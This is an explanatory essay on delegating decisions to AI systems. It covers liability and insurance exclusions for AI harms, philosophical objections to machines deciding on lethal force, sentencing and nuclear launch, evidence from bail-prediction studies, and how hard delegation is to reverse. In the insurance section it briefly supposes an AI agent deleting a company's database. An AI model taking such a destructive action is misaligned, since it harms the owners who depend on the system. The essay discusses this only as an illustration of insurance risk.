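A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. An uninsured company with $2 million that causes $50 million of harm can cover only 4% of it. Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes by default.

Insurers have begun to restrict cover for harm involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard wordings that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, which would include agents built on language models. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its policies for directors and professionals. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, so a claim might be excluded even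 if an AI tool played only a small part. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. The filings do not show how many policies contain such exclusions.

Other insurers see a market for AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot whose accuracy gradually declines, but it may not help the owner of an agent that deletes a database while its average performance stays the same, because the expected performance already included a small chance of such a disaster.

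A faulty model can also cause losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. An insurer can absorb a hundred unrelated claims a year far more easily than ten thousand from that model in one day. Insurers therefore have a sensible reason to exclude AI, but doing so leaves companies uninsured against the failures they could least afford.

### Paying and answering

Strict liability closes the compensation gap even if philosophers still disagree about who is responsible. Matthias himself notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Strict liability is also fair in a simple way, because the company that profits from a system pays for the harm the system does. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm, provided that victims sue and its insurer charges less for safer systems.

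But this kind of liability is easy to impose because little has to be proved about the person who pays. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. A payment therefore isn't proof that anyone did wrong, or an explanation of what happened. Knight Capital paid its $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. A company can even treat compensation as a running cost and carry on as before, which may be acceptable when refunds are late but not when people die.

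Himmelreich's rescue leader owed an explanation even though she deserved no blame, and a principal who delegates to a machine owes one too. The principal should be able to say what failure rate she accepted, on what evidence, and why she thought the people at risk should bear it. The law can require some of this explanation separately from compensation. Britain's 2024 act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars to learn how to prevent them, not to establish blame. A family could learn from the inspectors' reports why someone died, even when the insurer has already paid and no one has committed a crime.

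## Should some decisions never be delegated?

Compensation and explanations come after a harm. Some critics think people should keep certain decisions even if a machine would never make a mistake. One way to test their objections is to imagine such a machine and ask whether the critics would still object to it.

### Killed by a machine

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks some decisions should never be delegated. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), he separates the question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks no level of performance would settle the second question.

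The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian deaths against the military gain. Asaro reads these rules as duties to deliberate. For example, Red Cross guidance says that civilians lose their protection while taking a direct part in fighting. To apply it, a soldier has to judge how much military harm someone's act would do, how directly, and whether the person means to help one side. A commander can pass this duty only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, which a machine can't. Asaro concludes that a person must make an informed decision in every use of lethal force, with enough training and time to think it through, so confirming a list of targets on a screen would not be enough.

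Part of his case is out of date. He wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could weigh contradictory legal arguments and learn from them, but language models now routinely argue both sides of a case. His moral argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a machine recognised civilians better than any soldier, he would still have it only advise the soldier.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued similarly in a 2013 report that even if armed robots saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In that case, no technical competence could justify using them. He thought someone should have to take responsibility for each death, including the deaths of enemy fighters. He also worried that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do more, whereas a soldier might spare someone he could lawfully shoot. Human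 Rights Watch adds that such weapons reduce their targets to data points.

But ordinary warfare often fails the same test. A gunner who shells a map coordinate 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the people there individually. Sharkey (2018) points out that dignity is an ambiguous concept and that other weapons also compromise it, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. An article in Lawfare accepts that these weapons may prove disastrous but denies that autonomy by itself violates anyone's dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether such weapons could meet a standard of basic respect under some conditions.

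A commander who sends drones to attack tanks in a particular area has made a decision, as has one who orders a place shelled, and the two decisions differ mainly in how specific they are. This weakens a reply Asaro could make, that somebody at least decided to shell that place. The dignity objection seems most convincing when a machine picks out individual people to kill and least when it shoots down missiles. Asaro himself is willing to discuss exemptions for missile defences.

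### Sentenced by a machine

Judges and doctors usually have more time than soldiers, and they owe duties to a particular person. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that someone facing life in prison deserves a judge who sees them as a moral equal and makes the decision her own. If the judge only reads out a program's sentence, nobody has done this, even if she would have chosen the same sentence. Susienka thinks delegation also harms the judge, because people who stop applying the law to actual defendants may stop asking whether the law is right. Her objections would therefore apply even to a perfect program, and probably to one that judges could overrule, since she expects them to use that power rarely.

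Susienka makes this claim only for some high-stakes decisions and wants the public to decide which ones. A defendant might still disagree if she knows that the program would release her, while the judge, at the end of a long day, would probably jail her. If a human decision is meant to protect her dignity, she should be able to waive it, and many people in her position would. But she can't waive the public's interest in having judges who keep questioning the law.

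People also defend human judges by saying they can explain their decisions. Cox (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, rejects this defense because human judges don't provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. But she thinks uncertainty about which values are correct also weakens the claim that machines would decide better.

### Value judgements

The philosopher Scott Robbins would divide decisions by their content. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), he would let an image-recognition program report that a man is alone and loitering but not that he is "suspicious", because that word condemns the man as well as describing him. If a program applies the word for reasons nobody can see, people lose control of what counts as grounds for suspicion. His dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), concludes that handing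 moral decisions to machines always means losing meaningful human control.

*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) gives four reasons against delegating evaluation to machines. First, nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Second, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Third, they would be able to change people's values. Fourth, people assess an evaluation by the reasons behind it, which current AI can't supply. Language models can now state reasons for almost anything, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

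The first of these grounds implies that it makes little sense to imagine a system whose evaluations are never wrong. No track record could show that a program correctly evaluates whether a defendant should be in jail, because that evaluation can't be checked against events the way a forecast that she will miss her court date can.

The line between facts and values is harder to draw than Robbins suggests. "Loitering", his example of a description, already implies that someone has no good reason to be there. Or suppose officials decide to jail everyone whose predicted risk of missing court is above 40%. The program produces only a number, as Robbins would like, but that number determines who goes to jail. The officials made their value judgement once, for everyone, when they chose the cut-off and decided that missed court dates were what mattered. Whether people stay in control depends on whether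 anyone reconsiders those choices.

### The Pope's demand

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed" and urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

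A system that never erred would meet that last concern but not the demand for oversight, because "always" leaves no exception for good performance. But oversight is a looser requirement than Asaro's human decision in every case, and a person who watches a weapon and can stop it might satisfy it. The Pope's adjectives, if taken seriously, rule out oversight by a tired official who approves whatever appears on the screen.

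### What refusal costs

These arguments are easier to accept if people make good decisions. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests just after a break and almost none just before the next one. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session, so tiredness may explain much less of the pattern than the study suggested.

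Better evidence comes from bail hearings, where American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites bail as a case where algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. The main study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on some of the cases to predict who would fail to appear, and tested it on others.

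The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. If the program jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as many failures as the judges had, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. In a city with 100,000 such defendants a year, that would mean jailing about 15,000 people instead of about 26,000. The simulations also suggested that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges made their worst mistakes with the riskiest defendants, releasing almost half of the 1% that the program rated most likely to flee. More than half of those released failed to appear.

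The estimates have a serious weakness, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if judges had released them. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 whose families came to court, and six of them fail to appear. She jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have failed to appear. A program that uses only the records will estimate a 10% risk for all 100, when the true risk is 22%. It will then recommend releasing people whom the judge had good reason to jail.

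Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The program can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because they know what happened to everyone in both groups. The program's choices prevented more failures than the strict judges' choices, which is good evidence that the judges were not jailing the riskiest people first.

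This comparison works only for jailing people whom some judges had released. The 41.9% figure comes from a simulation of releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants, so the figure is less certain. Still, even a quarter of that gain would spare thousands of people a stay in jail, and someone who insists on human judgement to protect defendants' dignity also has to consider how jail affects it.

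Asaro would let the program advise the judge. That leaves the decision to a human but may lose much of the benefit. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

Refusing to delegate decisions in war may lead to more deaths. Heyns reported the argument that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, armies might be obliged to use them. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it.

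### Choices made before the shooting starts

An adviser is of little use when there are only seconds to decide. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro argues that a last-minute human veto is least reliable in these situations. He imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van and then see one. They must decide whether to shoot without knowing whether it carries explosives or a family.

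Suppose holding fire on a hostile van would get five soldiers killed and shooting a harmless one would kill four civilians. If every life counts equally, shooting saves lives on average when the chance that the van is hostile is above about 44%. If the army counts a civilian's life twice as much as a soldier's, the threshold rises to about 62%. Santoro wants senior people to make this choice in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because soldiers under fire will make it inconsistently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing each shot. This fits US policy, which requires human judgement about using a weapon but not about every target.

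Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator has no information that the machine lacks, as was nearly true of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It is weaker when a person can draw on knowledge from outside the system. Santoro asks why a human should do better than a model in a situation too novel for the model. Sometimes a human does, by thinking about what the other side could be trying to achieve.

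Asaro instead thinks that when people decide as badly as machines because they have too little time and information, we should blame whoever designed the job. Armies can sometimes give crews more time, for instance by using remotely controlled weapons to keep them out of danger, but not when a missile is a minute away. In that case Santoro is right that the important decisions come earlier, and senior officers should answer for them.

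### Nuclear launch

The use of nuclear weapons is the decision governments have come closest to jointly refusing to delegate. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In that year's Nuclear Posture Review, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

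The pledge by France, Britain and the United States is broader than the American–Chinese one because it also covers the information that leads to a decision. None of these statements is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia joined neither joint statement. The statements also allow AI in early-warning systems, so a president with complete formal control over the decision could still depend on a machine's report that missiles were coming.

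It would be very hard to get strong evidence that a machine could safely decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year. For false alarms to be ten times rarer than real attacks, the system could raise only one every 10,000 years on average. By the 3/p rule, testers would need 30,000 years without a false alarm to show this. They could simulate those years, but only with conditions they had thought of. They may fail to imagine errors like the one in September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His one good guess doesn't show that people are generally better at judging such alarms.

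Even convincing evidence might not change the pledges. Each state would have to convince its rivals, who can't inspect the software and would have to assume the worst in a crisis. A machine could also reliably do the wrong thing. Governments threaten retaliation to prevent an attack, but if deterrence fails, a leader may decide that killing millions more people would achieve nothing. A machine that always carried out the threat would prevent the leader from making that choice.

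Some states may still be tempted to delegate nuclear decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the more a country fears losing its ability to strike back, the more risk it will accept from automation. The paper also describes safer uses, such as processing information faster so that leaders have more time to think. The pledges allow these uses, and a ban on all automation would probably make accidents more likely.

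### Taking a decision back

A principal might accept more risk from delegation if she could reverse it later. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says that people don't mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which ones. But choosing which decisions to delegate means little if nobody can change that choice later.

Agencies can sometimes return automated decisions to people. Michigan's unemployment agency gave fraud findings back to trained staff after less than two years. This is harder once the staff have left. Suppose 200 officers each decide 500 cases a year, and an agency automates the work and keeps 20 of them. If it then finds a serious fault and switches the system off, those 20 can handle only 10,000 of the 100,000 cases a year. If hiring and training replacements takes 18 months, 135,000 people will be waiting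 by then. The agency may well decide that a faulty system is better than none, and switching it off would be even harder if the remaining officers had lost their skills through disuse.

Delegating a decision can also remove the evidence that it should be taken back. Kleinberg and colleagues could compare their program with judges because judges were still deciding, and deciding differently. If a program settled every bail case, nobody would learn how the people it never released would have behaved. A court could avoid this by leaving a random tenth of cases to judges. This would keep some judges experienced and allow a fair comparison, but some defendants would get a worse decision.

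Delegation is harder to reverse when rivals are involved. If one navy's missile defences fire within a second and another's wait 30 seconds for an officer, the second navy has to automate or risk losing its ships. Once both have automated, each government still has the formal authority to go back, but neither can safely do so without the other's agreement, even if both would prefer the slower arrangement. Neither can easily check the other's software, either. Such agreements are much easier to reach before anyone depends on the machines, which is a good reason to make the nuclear pledges now.

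### Which objections could better systems answer?

| Objection | Would a system that never erred remove it? |
|---|---|
| Machines mistake civilians for combatants or clouds for missiles | Yes |
| Nobody can foresee what the system will do | Mostly, if people could know that it never erred |
| Machines can't give the real reasons for a judgement | No, but a more transparent system might |
| Nobody has borne the weight of a death or a sentence | No |
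| Value judgements have no agreed test of error | No, because nobody could establish that it never erred |
| Rivals can't verify how the system works | No, they would need inspections or some other proof |
| The principal can't take the decision back | No, and a perfect record would make people less likely to keep an alternative ready |

The remaining objections are not equally strong. The last two are practical, and governments or agencies could reduce them with inspections, spare staff and early agreements. The demand that a person bear the weight of a decision is moral, and people have to balance it against its drawbacks. It is a strong reason to keep a judge in a murder trial, where there is time to deliberate and the sentence may last a lifetime. It is a much weaker reason to keep someone in jail before trial if the only argument for jailing her is that a person made the decision.
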